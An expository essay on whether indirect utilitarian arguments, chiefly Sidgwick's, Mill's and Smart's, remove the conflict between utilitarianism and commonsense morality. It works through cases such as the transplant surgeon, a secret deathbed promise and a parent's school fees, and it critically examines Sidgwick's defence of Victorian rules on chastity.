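# Indirect utilitarian justifications of commonsense morality, and whether they remove its conflict with utilitarianism

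## What utilitarianism and commonsense morality say, and how they can conflict

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Commonsense morality is the set of rules, virtues, permissions and attachments that most people in a society accept without deriving them from a theory. The two appear to conflict, because commonsense morality forbids some harms that would do good on balance, lets people favour themselves and those close to them, and treats a promise as binding even when breaking it would help someone more. Many utilitarians reply that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because commonsense rules and attachments do a great deal of good. This kind of reply is an indirect justification, which defends a rule, motive or habit by the good that comes of having it rather than the good done by each act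 that follows from it.

The classic utilitarians were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defined objectively right conduct as whatever will produce "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", taking into account everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. By happiness he meant the surplus of pleasure over pain, with equal amounts cancelling out. Later utilitarians often replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences, but the conflict with commonsense morality arises either way, and "well-being" can stand for both. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry points out. If ninety people each gain one unit of well-being and ten people each lose twenty, most people are better off, but total well-being falls by 110.

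Utilitarianism in this form (act utilitarianism) evaluates each act separately, and only by its consequences. A promise therefore matters only because of what will happen if one breaks it. Much of the literature refers to consequentialism, the wider family of views on which the value of outcomes determines what is right, whatever makes outcomes valuable.

Utilitarians also differ over whether the right act is the one that actually turns out best or the one with the best prospects. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, borrow an example from Donald Regan in which one act has an even chance of producing ten units of good or none, while another is sure to produce nine. The first act produces five units on average, so a sensible agent chooses the second, even if, unknown to anyone, the first would have produced ten. In the four cases below, the agent knows enough about the stakes that the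 same act is right by both standards.

### Constraints, options and special obligations

Much of commonsense morality is compatible with utilitarianism. Like utilitarianism, it counts suffering as bad, and it includes a duty to help others. The conflict comes from three parts of commonsense morality, which McNaughton and Rawling also take to be the distinguishing features of deontology, the family of theories on which producing good is not the only thing that fundamentally matters.

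A constraint is a ban on doing certain things, such as killing or lying, even when doing them would produce more good. People disagree about how strict constraints are. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder, whereas others think a constraint can be broken to prevent a catastrophe. On either view, a person may have to pass up the best outcome. Constraints are also hard to translate into utilitarian terms. Suppose I can stop you killing two innocent people only by killing another innocent person myself. If killing were wrong only because killings are very bad, I should kill that person, since that leaves fewer killings. A strict constraint still forbids me to do it, because it concerns what I do, not how many killings there are.

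An option is a permission to do less than the most good, for example by keeping money for oneself. Someone who does more than the minimum earns admiration for going beyond duty. Under utilitarianism as defined above, no act can go beyond duty, since anything short of the best available act is wrong.

A special obligation is a duty to particular people, such as our children, our friends or those to whom we have made a promise. We take on some of these obligations openly, as in promising, and others tacitly, as in friendship. A few, such as duties to our parents, are not chosen at all. Here too, utilitarians cannot accommodate such obligations by adding that parental care is valuable. That would give everyone the common aim of increasing parental care, and McNaughton and Rawling observe that this aim could require me to neglect my own children if that led other parents to look after theirs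 better.

Critics make two complaints against utilitarianism, that it permits too much and that it demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* entry treats them as independent. The first rests on the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save two, and the second on the intuition that it is not wrong to decline to give up your own life for two others. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, believed in duties to keep promises and not to harm people alongside a general duty to promote the good, so his view escapes the first complaint but remains open to the second. Some philosophers reject both complaints. *Précis of The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1991) summarises a book-length attack on the ordinary beliefs that morality limits how much we must sacrifice and that it forbids some acts even when they would promote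 the overall good.

### Four cases

The first case, from Smart's (1956) *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, involves two friends on a desert island. One is dying, and the other promises to see that the dying man's fortune goes to a jockey club. After being rescued, the survivor thinks a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart conceded that the survivor would have to lie whenever people asked what the friend wanted, and that breaking the promise would slightly weaken the survivor's habit of keeping promises. He still favoured the hospital on utilitarian grounds, though he was "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. By ordinary standards, the promise is binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* entry, most people do not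 think a slightly better result justifies breaking a promise. Presumably, though, few would insist on the jockey club if thousands of lives depended on the money.

A surgeon has five patients who will die without organ transplants. A sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, has tissue compatible with all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case stipulates that the recipients will emerge healthy, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch the surgeon, and the surgeon knows all this to a high degree of probability. Utilitarianism then implies that the surgeon is morally required to kill the sixth patient. Most people find this abominable. Counting a killing as worse than an ordinary death does little to remove the conflict, because we can change the case so that the five are dying from attempted murders. Doing nothing then results in five killings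 instead of one, and most people still think the surgeon should not operate. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should kill the patient and reply that nobody should trust intuitions about a hospital so unlike real ones.

Now suppose a parent has saved money for a daughter's schooling but could instead send it to a charity that would save the lives of several strangers. If those are the only effects, utilitarianism requires the parent to send it. It would favor a stranger even if the difference were small, preferring x+1 units of good for the stranger to x units for someone close, as long as the choice had no further effects on anyone's character or relationships. Commonsense morality permits the parent to put the daughter first and, up to a point, requires it. Many people would think that a father who left his daughter without schooling to fund the charity had failed her, however much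 they admired the charity.

In the fourth case, a comfortably off donor is deciding how much to give away and to whom. The donor's shoes are dirty but serviceable, and the $100 for a new pair would save a life if it went to the right charity. Utilitarianism implies that the donor should give the $100, and the same reasoning applies to the next $100. Kagan (1982), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, says that there is no limit to the sacrifices morality can require, though the agent's own well-being counts too. The donor should therefore keep giving until a further gift would reduce their own well-being by as much as it raised other people's. The money should go wherever it does the most good, whether or not the donor has any tie to the place or the people. The same difficulty arises when someone spends an evening watching television, or teaches philosophy when they could work for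 an aid agency. On the commonsense view, the donor ought to give something, deserves credit for giving more, and may prefer a local hospice to a more effective charity abroad. Some utilitarians soften their view by dropping the word "wrong" and ranking acts only as better or worse, but buying the shoes still ranks far below donating the money.

### The criterion of rightness and the decision procedure

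Utilitarians mostly reject the picture of a utilitarian as someone who calculates before acting, because they distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an action right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when choosing. A decision procedure is the way an agent actually decides what to do. Similarly, total return is the measure of a good investment, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. Bentham did not expect people to run through the calculation before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the one we consciously aim at.

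Smart gives an example in which a way of deciding that utilitarians have reason to encourage leads to a wrong act. In 1938 a man is drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden, and a passer-by dives in and pulls him out. The man is Hitler, and by the utilitarian criterion the rescue is wrong. His forelock and moustache are visible, so a rescuer with time to work out the probabilities would have grounds for holding back. But there is no time, and a readiness to dive in without reflection saves many other people. Smart added that a utilitarian who knew the man's identity should still praise the rescuer, since the next drowning man may be Churchill and praise strengthens the useful disposition to rescue people.

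This distinction does not alter the criterion, whereas rule consequentialism does, by making an act wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The distinction also does not resolve the four cases by itself. The rescuer had only seconds to decide, but the survivor of the desert island has had the whole voyage home to think about the jockey club.

### Conflicts over verdicts, reasons and motives

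Two moralities can disagree about what to do, why to do it, and what the agent should care about. In the surgeon's case, utilitarianism and commonsense morality plainly conflict about what to do, since no choice satisfies both. The donor's case is milder, because a donor with no dependants can satisfy both by giving away nearly everything. They disagree about whether the donor may give less.

Utilitarianism and commonsense morality can recommend the same act for different reasons. If the charity in the parent's case were useless and paying for the schooling were the best use of the money, both would favour the daughter. For the utilitarian, however, her good counts for no more than any other child's, and the parent just happens to be well placed to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes obligations of this kind as derivative, meaning that they come from the general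 duty to do the most good and lapse as soon as the parent can do more good elsewhere. On the commonsense view, being her parent is a reason in itself. Agreement in practice is a poor guide to agreement in reasons because, as Sidgwick remarked, one can connect almost any method of reaching moral conclusions with almost any ultimate reason by making a suitable, and often plausible, assumption.

Utilitarianism and commonsense morality can also seem to conflict over motives. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) discusses a friend who asks for help moving apartments. If I have to calculate whether helping would promote the impersonal good, I have not acted as a friend, even if I turn up and carry the boxes. Bernard Williams similarly complained that a husband who weighs up consequences before saving his drowning wife rather than a stranger has "one thought too many". Utilitarians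 can reply, as Pettit, himself a consequentialist, does, that if people do more good by acting from love or loyalty than from universal benevolence, then love and loyalty are the better motives by utilitarian standards. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had already protested that no sound utilitarian expected a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in mind.

An argument that removes one of these conflicts may leave the others. If a utilitarian shows that unreflecting parental love does more good than any more detached attitude, the conflict over motives is gone. But when the loving parent pays the school fees and the strangers die, the utilitarian criterion still makes that payment wrong, even if blaming the parent would be pointless. Richard Arneson has argued that this involves no inconsistency, and that seems correct, but most people are reluctant to think of family life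 and friendship as a source of regular, blameless wrongdoing. Similarly, a surgeon who declines to operate because the secret would probably get out and frighten patients away from hospitals reaches the ordinary verdict. But most people would think the surgeon has missed the main reason, which is that the man in the sixth room has a claim not to be killed.

### Three claims about how well commonsense morality does

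Utilitarians who defend commonsense morality make claims of different strengths. The weakest, the tendency claim, is that its rules generally promote well-being. The best-available claim is that no other morality people could really hold would promote well-being better. The conformity claim is that a utilitarian should in practice almost always do what commonsense morality says.

A morality can generally promote well-being without being the best one available. A society might have rules against violence, theft and lying that do enormous good, but recognise no duty to help anyone abroad. If its members could also learn and keep a modest duty of giving, without weakening their commitment to the other rules, a better morality would be available to them.

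The best-available claim can be true and the conformity claim false, even though it seems that the best morality would be the one to follow. The best-available claim is about what a whole population holds, while the conformity claim is about what one person should do while everyone else goes on holding it. Suppose no morality that people could really live by does better than one on which parents put their own children first. A single parent who quietly sends the school fees to the charity saves the strangers' lives without changing what the population believes. Sidgwick accordingly held that even after establishing that commonsense morality has a general utilitarian basis, one still has to ask what method of deciding a utilitarian should adopt.

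Such departures threaten the conformity claim only if they are common. Smart considered a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases, and thought it absurd to obey the rule when one knows for certain that breaking it would do more good. An agent who followed his advice and identified every exception correctly would still keep the rule 99% of the time, which is close enough to "almost always". Secret promises to dying friends are rare, but well-off parents face choices like the one over school fees with a large share of their family's spending.

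These claims run from weaker to stronger in how much they concede to ordinary morality, although the stronger ones do not strictly entail the weaker ones. A person can have good reason to follow a second-best convention because everyone else follows it, as a driver keeps to the usual side of the road even if the other side would have been a better choice for the country. So the conformity claim could hold in a society whose morality could be improved. The claim also concerns only verdicts, so a utilitarian who kept every promise could still think that promises matter only because of the consequences of keeping them.

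## Sidgwick's argument that commonsense morality is unconsciously utilitarian

Sidgwick gave the most thorough early defence of the tendency claim in Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that commonsense morality is "at least unconsciously Utilitarian", and in the next chapter that no utilitarian should accept it as it stands. He was joining a dispute more than a century old about why people approve of the character traits they do.

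### Hume and Smith on usefulness and approval

In *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his 1751 book on morals, Hume observed that we approve of useful traits and asked whose interest makes us approve. It cannot be only our own, because we praise generous deeds in distant countries and past centuries. He gave the example of an Athenian statesman who got a rival banished, then secretly followed him to offer him money for his exile. We admire this even though nobody alive gains from it. Hume concluded that other people's happiness pleases us through sympathy, so we like whatever tends to produce it, including character traits.

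Adam Smith agreed with his friend Hume that the qualities we count as virtues are useful or agreeable to somebody. But in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he denied that their usefulness is the main source of our approval. If it were, we would praise a man for the same reason that we commend a chest of drawers. Smith thought that our approval comes first from a sense of propriety, which we have when we imagine someone's situation and find that our feelings agree with theirs. When a soldier gives up his life to save his officer, we admire him for seeing his own life as a bystander would, and mostly reflective people go on to notice that such soldiers are useful. Smith thought that philosophers overrate usefulness because they consider cruelty or kindness in general, which makes the effects easier to notice than the sympathy and resentment that a particular act would arouse.

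Scholars dispute how far apart Hume and Smith were. Martin (1990), in *Utility and Morality*, describes their views on utility as practically opposite, whereas *Hume and Smith on utility, agreeableness, propriety, and moral approval* (2019) presents Smith's theory as an improvement that Hume could have welcomed. Sidgwick needed only the point they shared, that the traits people approve of are useful. If even a critic as sharp as Smith admitted this, then morality and utility match to that extent, whatever causes the approval.

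Sayre-McCord warns in *Sentiments and Spectators* (2014) against reading Smith as a utilitarian. The reactions of an imagined onlooker, the impartial spectator, set Smith's moral standard, and the spectator's pattern of approval does not fit the principle of utility. This is compatible with what Smith conceded to Hume, because a trait can be useful on the whole even if the spectator applauds particular acts that do less good than some alternative. For example, gratitude is useful, but we may still applaud a man who repays an old kindness with money that a stranger needed more.

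### The cumulative argument

Sidgwick was well aware of the gap between saying that virtues produce happiness and saying that the right act is always the one that produces the most. A critic could accept the first claim but argue that commonsense morality and utilitarianism diverge in the details. Sidgwick set out to show that they agree in much of the detail too, and that these points of agreement together are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

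Sidgwick did not mean that people secretly calculate what will promote happiness, or that their ancestors did. The further back he looked, the less people seemed to connect their moral rules with effects on happiness. They admired courage as directly as they admired any other beauty, and they kept to custom for fear of the gods. Aristotle, for example, limited the virtue of courage to dangers in war. We can explain this limit by how often invasion threatened a Greek state and how much each citizen's happiness depended on its survival, but he did not give this explanation. Sidgwick therefore called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form" of morality.

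Nearly every moral theory would lead us to expect that the rules against violence, theft and lying do good, so this alone is weak evidence for Sidgwick's view. The accepted exceptions to a rule, and the weight people give it in different settings, are more informative. People expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and they do not expect complete candour from a diplomat who has secrets to keep. When people cannot say exactly what a rule requires, they argue about effects. Couples who disagree about what husbands and wives owe each other, for instance, tend to predict what would happen if everyone lived by the rule they favour.

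Sidgwick found the same need for a common standard in politics. Conservatives want to protect the expectations people have formed under existing institutions, and reformers want a fairer distribution. The ordinary notion of justice includes both concerns but provides no way to rank them, while a utilitarian can weigh one group's disappointment against another's gain. This is an advantage of utilitarianism, but a utilitarian may still settle the conflict differently from most people.

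Sidgwick also argued from differences between societies, using examples from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart. People treated theft as a minor offence where they needed little labour to live, as Stewart believed of the South Sea Islands. They condemned lending at interest where commerce was undeveloped, because the typical borrower was in desperate need. They excused private killing where the law did not reliably punish crime. Sidgwick inferred that moral codes vary with the effects of conduct on happiness, or at least with the effects that people foresaw and cared about. This qualification makes the claim easier to defend but much less informative, because even a code that ignores the suffering of slaves fits it if the slave-owners did not care about that suffering.

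Some of Sidgwick's examples show less agreement between commonsense morality and utilitarianism than they appear to. He observed that after a railway accident the public demands severe punishment for carelessness it would otherwise have forgiven, and he took this as practical agreement with the utilitarian view that punishment is for prevention. But an equally careless signalman whose trains happened not to collide created the same risk, so a public concerned with prevention would want him punished as well. Anger at the deaths seems to explain the public's demand better.

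Sidgwick also wrote that utilitarians need only show that each existing rule has some clear tendency to produce happiness, not that it is better than any other. He did not want commonsense morality to match utilitarianism perfectly, because utilitarianism would then have had nothing to correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), many readers have felt that he slanted his comparison of moral theories against utilitarianism's rivals. One way to check is to ask whether a rival theory could explain his examples equally well.

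### Promises, family duties and chastity

Sidgwick's argument is strongest for promise-keeping. People rely on promises, and breaking one disappoints the person who relied on it and makes others less ready to trust. This explains why we think it worse to break a promise on which someone has acted than to break a pledge to give up drink. The effects of breaking promises also explain the accepted exceptions. A promise obtained by fraud or force does not bind, and it would be bad for everyone if people could gain by fraud and force. A large change of circumstances weakens a promise, since breaking it would no longer disappoint the expectations it created, but different ones. Most people also think that a promise lapses if keeping it would injure the person to whom it was made.

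Someone who believes that promises bind in themselves can also explain much of this. A victim of fraud never freely agreed to the real terms, and someone who would be harmed by the keeping of a promise made to them will normally release the promiser. The two explanations differ on Smart's desert island case, where the man who received the promise is dead and only the promiser knows about it. Breaking the promise would disappoint no living person's expectations, so Sidgwick's main reason for keeping it no longer applies. Yet by ordinary standards the promiser still owes something to his dead friend.

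Sidgwick's defence of special obligations starts from Bentham's dictum that everybody counts for one, and nobody for more than one. Sidgwick read this as a rule for measuring happiness, not a requirement to spread our help evenly, which might be a poor way to produce happiness. Affection is one of our greatest pleasures, and caring about a few people is how most of us become able to care about more. Without special ties, he said, borrowing from Aristotle, we would feel only "a watery kindness" for people in general. Our families and friends also expect our help and are hurt when they don't get it. Finally, children need years of care and training, and Sidgwick reported the common belief that no known institution except the family provides this even tolerably well.

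Most of this still seems right, but it supports a general practice of looking after one's own, and the parent with the school fees is asking about a single payment. Sidgwick also relied on the factual premise that most people lack the power or the knowledge to do much good to more than a very small number of others, which is false of a donor whose $100 would save a life abroad. His conclusions also sometimes differed from most people's views. He concluded that if a sudden and unforeseeable disaster strikes someone, I must help until further effort would take away more happiness than it gave, which few people would recognise as the ordinary duty of rescue.

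Of Sidgwick's examples, chastity has aged worst. Victorian opinion condemned an unchaste woman more harshly than an unchaste man. Sidgwick thought this puzzling on any non-utilitarian view of morality. By ordinary standards the man is usually more to blame, because he acts more deliberately and has done the persuading. Sidgwick's explanation was that society has more at stake in women's chastity. If wives are unfaithful, he thought, men cannot be secure in their affection for their children, and this undermines family life. He thought unfaithful husbands also do harm, but that families can survive it.

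Hume, in *Of Political Society*, had already called infidelity "much more pernicious in women than in men" and derived the stricter rule for women from that. In his earlier *Treatise*, as *Notes on Hume's Treatise* sets out, he traced the different duties of the sexes to the "trivial and anatomical observation" that a man, unlike a woman, can mistake someone else's child for his own. Hume also noticed that people applied the rule to women past childbearing, even though this reason doesn't apply to them. He attributed that partly to our habit of extending general rules beyond their original purpose, and partly to the bad example that older women would otherwise set.

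Sidgwick went on to defend the treatment of prostitutes, arguing that only severe contempt and exclusion kept them apart from other women and stopped the "contagion of unchastity" from spreading. He thought this was enough to make a utilitarian support the established rule, even if breaking it did harm only because of the censure that followed. Orsi points out in *Sidgwick and the Morality of Purity* that the unhappiness of women living under that contempt was one of the reasons for condemning prostitution. Their unhappiness may well give an individual man a reason to stay away, given how society will treat the woman, but it is circular as a defence of the contempt itself, because it counts the suffering the rule inflicts in the rule's favour.

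Bernard Williams complained that Sidgwick used the notion of purity fairly uncritically, and Derek Parfit replied that a careful reader will find him saying that purity forbids nothing. Orsi thinks each is partly right, because Sidgwick distinguished whether conduct is wrong in itself from whether society should go on condemning it. Sidgwick found nothing intrinsically wrong with seeking sexual pleasure for its own sake, but he wanted to preserve a general aversion to it to protect family life. Orsi does find him quite uncritical about the sexual double standard. It is far from obvious that this standard made utilitarian sense, since Sidgwick himself thought men's infidelity harmed families.

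The double standard is a problem for Sidgwick's argument whether or not it increased happiness overall in Victorian England. If it did, an indirect justification of commonsense morality will justify some of its prejudices along with its promises and friendships, which is not what people hoped for from a reconciliation. If it did not, Sidgwick found a persuasive rationale for a rule that made people worse off, and some of his other rationales may be no better. The second possibility seems likelier, because he described the benefit to husbands and children with some care and barely considered the harm to women. A simpler explanation of the rule is that it suited men, who had most of the power to enforce it.

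Sidgwick's argument is stronger for the rule that we should keep promises. Nearly everyone both makes and receives promises, so the same people bear the rule's burdens and enjoy its benefits, and the rule would be hard to sustain if the burdens outweighed the benefits. When a rule burdens one group and benefits another, a plausible account of its social utility is much weaker evidence for his view.

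### Why a utilitarian cannot take ordinary morality whole

A theory popular in Sidgwick's time seemed to support trusting inherited rules. It held that people come to dislike acts that cause them pain, fear the resentment of others (especially chiefs and gods), and feel some sympathy with other victims. Conversation and imitation make these dislikes more alike, parents pass them on, and eventually everyone forgets where they came from. Sidgwick thought this was partly true of particular moral sentiments and rules, though not of the most abstract principles. If it were the whole truth, commonsense morality would contain accumulated experience of what makes people happy, and a utilitarian could simply use it.

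Sidgwick refused to take that step for two reasons. First, he thought Smith was right that we sympathise with the impulses behind an act as well as with its effects. A bystander who shares a wronged man's anger may approve of a revenge that benefits nobody. Second, even if moral sentiments did come entirely from experience of pleasure and pain, they would only be as accurate as the average person's understanding of an act's consequences, and Sidgwick thought that understanding had always been badly distorted.

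People's actions have always affected more people than they sympathize with. For example, the commonly accepted duties that Sidgwick lists include showing more kindness to our fellow countrymen than to others and, "perhaps", more to people of our own race. Sidgwick identified narrow sympathy as a source of error, but he was not immune to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not rise above the racist and imperialist tendencies of the late Victorian period.

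Ignorance does similar damage, because people feel the indirect effects of conduct but trace them to the wrong causes, and so adopt moral remedies that do not work. A village might blame a failed harvest on impiety, for example, and punish the impious. Where obedience is a strong habit, the wish to please superiors can shift the moral code towards what those superiors want. False religions also influence the code. Sidgwick added that followers of a religious teacher with unusual sensibilities may turn the teacher's personal aversions into duties for everybody.

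A moral sentiment that once did good can also become useless or harmful when circumstances change quickly. For example, Orsi mentions the argument that a ban on sex before marriage protected children from growing up in extreme hardship when there was no reliable contraception. Contraception has since weakened that argument, however good it was, and genetic testing has weakened the argument from uncertain paternity.

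Sidgwick thought that history supported this. The moralities of other ages and countries plainly contain mistakes when judged as means to happiness, so ours probably does too, and we overlook its mistakes because we are used to them. He concluded that a systematic utilitarian has to make a "thorough revision" of the ordinary rules.

### Whether moral norms evolve towards well-being

Sidgwick accepted that competition between societies tends to eliminate the worst moralities, because a community whose morality harms it badly enough tends to perish. But he gave two reasons for not trusting inherited norms on that ground. A bad morality is only one disadvantage among many, so a community with fertile land or good weapons can survive with foolish rules. More importantly, a morality could be perfect for keeping a community in existence and still leave its members less happy than they might be.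 For example, a code that turned every boy into a hardened soldier might help a community survive without making its members happier.

Selection between groups also operates regardless of how a group's rules affect outsiders. Hume remarked that robbers and pirates need rules of justice among themselves to hold their gangs together. A gang with good internal rules will outlast a quarrelsome one, and its victims will be worse off as a result.

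Modern research gives the tendency claim some support. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. Cooperation usually benefits its participants, so this is roughly what Sidgwick would have predicted. But the study did not measure anyone's well-being, and cooperation can harm outsiders, as when people show courage and loyalty in a raid on the next village. The seven behaviours also include deference to superiors, which Sidgwick counted among the sources of error.

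There is also evidence that a norm can persist after most people have stopped believing in it. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when Saudi custom gave husbands the final say over whether their wives took jobs. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men did. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of them the true level of support. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the men who had been told were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

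The experiment counts against the idea that a norm lasts because people keep finding it beneficial, though it did not establish that these households became happier. Many of these men already thought the norm was bad, and went along with it partly because they overestimated how many others disagreed with them. A utilitarian in Riyadh who took the norm's survival as evidence of its usefulness would have been misled. So the evidence favours the tendency claim for the broad cooperative core of morality, but gives much less reason to trust any particular rule just because it has lasted.

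### Conforming, reforming and adding new duties

Sidgwick thought that a utilitarian who does not accept ordinary morality whole still could not usefully work out an ideal code to follow instead. He argued that people already have a morality, which is as much a part of them as their other habits, and that if we subtract it from "an average Englishman", what remains is too hypothetical to write rules for. Herbert Spencer had proposed deriving moral rules from the perfect future society. Sidgwick replied that we cannot foresee such a society clearly enough, and that the best route to it might at first lead away from it.

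He also saw that a flawed rule may still be the best that people "can be got to obey". Attacking it might weaken an old habit without putting anything in its place. Sidgwick made this best-available claim only as a possibility and only about particular rules, never about commonsense morality as a whole. He thought comparison would show that some rules could be improved, and that utilitarians had a duty to help improve them.

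In the meantime, Sidgwick advised utilitarians to generally follow commonsense morality and encourage others to do so. He rejected both the awe of people who take ordinary morality for a divine code and the rebelliousness that reflective people tend to feel when they first discover that its rules are not reasonable in themselves. He saw morality as a mechanism that no politician or philosopher could have created, and that people's happiness depended on every day. To decide whether to change a rule, the utilitarian should compare the happiness expected from keeping it with that expected from *trying* to introduce another. A new rule can fail this test even if it would do more good once everyone held it.

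Sidgwick noted that an innovator who tries to change a moral rule suffers disapproval, which is painful and also makes it harder to do good in other ways. Timing matters a great deal, since an attack that brings social exclusion now might bring only mild disfavour in a few years, when the old rule has begun to lose its hold. He had reason to take such disapproval seriously. Orsi recounts that Sidgwick strongly advised his friend John Addington Symonds not to publish poems with homoerotic themes, and feared that exposure would endanger his own campaign for women's education at Cambridge.

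The effect on other people can be worse. A new rule may be too subtle for most of them to follow, or need more self-control than they have. Since it is easier to weaken a habit than to build one, they may copy the innovator in breaking the old rule without adopting the new one, and grow more careless about other rules as well. The innovator's own character is at risk too, because most of us find it easier to keep a rule when the people around us share it. Sidgwick weighed these risks against the value of a striking example of consistent utilitarianism. But the example fails if the new rule suits the innovator's convenience, because everyone will put it down to selfishness.

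These disadvantages count against a new rule that contradicts an old one. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians who merely add a duty to those people already recognise create no conflict through their own conduct. Commonsense morality already includes a duty of benevolence and leaves its extent vague, so someone who adopts a stricter version breaks no rule and sets no bad example. They may also recommend it to others in similar circumstances, but condemning everyone who declines to adopt it causes annoyance and may turn people against the example. Sidgwick expected much of moral reform to consist of firmer enforcement of existing rules that people respected in theory but neglected in practice, especially those requiring public spirit.

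This distinction separates two earlier cases that look alike because the money could save strangers in both. The donor without dependants who gives away nearly everything is adding a duty, so the gift has none of the drawbacks of breaking an old one. The parent who sends the school fees to a charity breaks a duty that other people recognise and that the daughter is relying on, so all the drawbacks Sidgwick describes count against that gift.

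These harms may not be great enough to justify keeping to the ordinary duty. If the fees would save several lives, it is hard to believe that the neighbours' disapproval and a somewhat weaker habit of parental care would outweigh them, although the daughter's own loss also counts. Sidgwick declined to estimate the harms in general because they vary so much from case to case, and said only that they form "an important rational check" on destructive innovations. That gives a utilitarian a presumption in favour of ordinary duties, which is weaker than the conformity claim. To establish the conformity claim, we would need some reason to think that people who try to spot the exceptions usually get them wrong.

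## Why following rules can do more good than calculating each case

Critics of utilitarianism used to complain that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an action will affect everyone's happiness. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill replied that one might as well say Christians cannot live by the Bible because they have no time to reread it before every decision. People have had all of human history to learn how murder and theft affect happiness, so someone tempted to steal does not have to work out the effects from scratch. Sailors, similarly, go to sea with a nautical almanac, a book of astronomical tables already calculated for them.

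Mill called rules of this kind secondary principles and compared them to signposts, which help travellers reach a destination without replacing it. He wrote that philosophers could already easily improve some of these rules. But he thought that until someone finds a better rule, philosophers should follow the existing ones like everybody else, and should appeal directly to happiness only when two rules conflict.

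This answers the complaint about lack of time, but it does not show that people should follow a rule when they do have time to think. A captain who sees rocks ahead steers away from them, whatever course he worked out from the almanac. A utilitarian who wants people to follow the rule even when they have time to think has to explain why they would do worse by using their own judgment.

### What goes wrong when people calculate

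In 1985 J. L. Mackie gave six reasons against using utilitarian calculation as an everyday morality, and Chappell's *Indirect Utilitarianism* (2005) reproduces them. The first is that we mostly lack the time and energy to calculate. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart thought we would go mad if we worked out the probable consequences of keeping every trivial promise. A habit of keeping them saves our energy for more important decisions.

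Mackie's second reason is that people usually lack the information to calculate, even when they have the time. A salesman who hides a fault in a machine can count his commission and the awkward conversation he avoids, but he may not know what the customer will use the machine for. If he follows a rule against deceiving customers, he avoids harms he could not have foreseen, because the rule reflects what people have learned from thousands of other sales.

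Third, our interests and affections distort our judgment. Smart imagined a man choosing between two jobs after informally promising to take the lower-paid one. He may underestimate how much breaking the promise would damage people's confidence, and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job. If he trusts the accepted rule, he is more likely to do what an unbiased act utilitarian would recommend.

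Mill had already considered the objection that utilitarians under temptation will see more good in breaking a rule than in keeping it. He answered that every moral code allows exceptions, and that people cheat their consciences under all of them. That is true, but some codes make this easier. Someone who thinks only a disaster can justify breaking a promise has to persuade himself that there is a disaster, while Smart's job-seeker only has to persuade himself that the better-paid job would do slightly more good.

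Mackie's fourth reason is weakness of will. A person may work out the right act and then fail to do it, and a rule adopted in advance can help. Someone who never drives after drinking does not have to decide whether it is safe to drive while alcohol is impairing their judgment. Keeping a rule takes willpower too, but people can more easily notice that they are breaking a simple rule than that they are biasing a calculation.

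The fifth reason is that other people will treat even a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones that look like it. The sixth is that a working morality must not demand so much that nobody comes close to complying. This last reason concerns the standards a society should teach, so it does little to excuse a rich donor who knows they could easily give more. R. M. Hare's two-level theory, which reserves utilitarian reasoning for moments of reflection, takes account of all six.

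Some of these reasons are weaker for more important decisions, because people can take a month over a serious choice and find out a good deal about its effects. But bias remains a problem, because the more someone stands to gain, the harder it is for them to judge fairly.

### The value of being predictable

Even an agent who never miscalculated would have a reason to follow rules, because other people have to make plans without seeing the agent's calculations. Suppose a builder promises to replace my roof in June. If I know she keeps her promises, I can order the tiles and arrange to stay with friends. If she will come only if replacing my roof is the best use of her time, I can't rely on her, since I don't know who else needs a roof. I might pay a second builder to stand by, which wastes money if the first one comes.

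Mill valued honesty for this sort of reason. He thought that every departure from the truth, even a lie that saves someone embarrassment, weakens people's trust in one another's word, on which social well-being mainly depends. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but wanted people to recognise these openly and define their limits, so that they damage trust as little as possible. The second exception is hard to contain in this way, because once patients know that doctors may lie to the dangerously ill, a doctor's good news reassures all of them less, including those who are recovering.

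The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore extended the point to other rules. He agreed with utilitarians that the right act is the one that does the most good, but he denied that pleasure is the only good. In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that if murder were common, people would spend much of their time worrying about their safety instead of doing something worthwhile. Promises make it easier to cooperate, and property rules let people put their energy to better use.

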